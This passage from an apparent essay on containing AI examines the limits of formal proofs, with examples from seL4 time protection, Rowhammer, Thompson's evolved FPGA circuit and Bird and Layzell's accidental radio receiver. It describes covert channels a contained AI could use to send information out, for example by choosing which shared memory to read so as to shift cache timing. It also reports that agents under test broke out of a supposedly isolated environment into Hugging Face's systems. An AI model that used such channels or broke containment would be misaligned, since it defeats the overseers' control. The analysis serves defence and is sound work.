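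But the work is slow, and much of it depends on chip makers. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 and Arm processors his group evaluated had no way to reset some of their internal state. A research platform based on RISC-V now has the necessary features. In a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with time protection?*, Sison (2026) still described the verification as ongoing. According to the slides, the first attempt to add the sets of addresses to seL4's specification left more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, even after some repairs. The team has since removed the main cause by changing its approach.

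One-way communication needs a further defence because a contained AI can send information out just by reading. Suppose an operator passes documents to the AI through shared memory that the AI can only read. The AI's choice of which parts to read changes the contents of the cache, which makes the operator's software run slightly faster or slower. According to the slides, copying the data into separate memory closes this kind of channel but adds roughly 19 to 34 percent overhead per page of memory.

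### What the repaired proofs still leave out

Buckley and colleagues exclude leaks through power consumption, temperature, sound and electromagnetic radiation, because these generally require an attacker to be nearby. They also exclude computers that run several cores at once, a category that includes nearly every modern machine. An attacker can still use any channel the model omits, whether the modellers left it out deliberately or did not know about it.

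However, a proof can protect against unknown attacks on a known component. If the kernel completely resets a component between programs, the model can let each program change it in any way. The modeller needs to know that the component exists but doesn't have to foresee how an attacker would use it. An attacker could still use a component that the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues give the example of moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small storage slots) that the kernel never reads or clears. One partition could leave a message there for the next, and the theorem might still hold.

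### Circuits that used physics nobody had modelled

People found the attacks above by studying how computers work, but automated search can find unmodelled physical effects without that understanding. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose internal connections can be reprogrammed. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The algorithm loaded random designs onto the real chip, scored how well they worked, and combined and altered the best ones over thousands of generations.

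An engineer would normally use a clock to measure the tones. Thompson provided none, and the algorithm found a circuit that worked without one. Several of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed their values. They apparently influenced the rest of the circuit through physical effects that a digital description of the chip leaves out. The design also worked less well on a different part of the same chip.

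Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a similar surprise in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal by itself. One circuit scored well by acting as a radio receiver, using parts of the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell had specified the output they wanted but not its source, and they hadn't counted radio waves among the circuit's inputs.

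Both searches used whatever raised the score, with no goal of escaping, and the physical hardware offered possibilities that the designers hadn't considered. Exploiting a proxy reward or a faulty world model follows the same pattern, except that these searches took place on real devices. A capable AI could combine such trial and error with knowledge of every published attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the evaluation organisation METR reported in August.

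### Can provable hardware close the gaps?

Omohundro thinks only AI and formal methods can solve Rowhammer. Ideally, engineers would design memory chips that provably behave as their digital model describes. For the faulty chips already in use, he proposes formally modeling the electrical effect and precisely describing every access pattern that triggers it. AI would then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns.

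Proofs about hardware design are already possible on a realistic scale. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* describes a machine-checked proof about Morello, an experimental processor architecture from Arm. The theorem is that no code can increase its available access rights during normal execution. The proof concerns the instruction set, which defines what each instruction does but not how long it takes or how much power it uses.

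A proof that a chip implements its digital model would rule out Rowhammer, because flipped bits violate the model, but it would not rule out leaks. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a random-number generator whose specification requires only that it return an integer. An implementation that returns a secret key meets this specification. Similarly, if the digital model doesn't specify timing, a chip can implement the model correctly and still reveal a secret through its timing. Omohundro also wants hardware that provably leaks no signals to an attacker's sensors, but that requires a separate theorem that includes a model of the sensors.

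He grants that powerful AI will search for weaknesses in the models. He answers that physicists have a complete theory of everything that happens below about 10¹¹ electron volts, whereas chemical bonds involve fewer than 10. Engineers could therefore calculate how much time and energy an AI would need to leave the range where the theory holds.

This answers the worry about unknown laws of physics, but none of the attacks in this section relied on unknown physics. Timing, radio reception and leaking electric charge were all well understood when people or algorithms exploited them. The models left them out because a model that included every physical effect in a chip with billions of transistors would be far too complicated for a proof. Omohundro suggests a stack of models, each justified by the more detailed one below it, and says engineers must also model ways an attacker could break the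 assumptions of the higher levels. That is sensible, but it again requires engineers to recognise which effects matter.

The better argument for provable hardware relies on defences that don't require designers to list every cause. If a contained AI's answers leave the machine only at fixed times, after a delay long enough for the slowest possible computation, an observer learns nothing from their timing, whatever made the computation faster or slower. A shielded room with its own power supply blocks many signals at once. Designers can also limit what an optimiser learns from its attempts. Thompson's algorithm succeeded because it could try thousands of circuits and see a score for each. An AI that can't observe the effects of its actions can't search this way, though it could still use what it already knows about the hardware.

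Such defences would make attacks much harder, and proofs could show that the hardware applies them correctly. But the proofs would also need assumptions about what passes through the shielding and what an outside observer can detect. A capable optimiser would have reason to look for exceptions to those assumptions, and only tests on the physical machine could show whether it was likely to find one.
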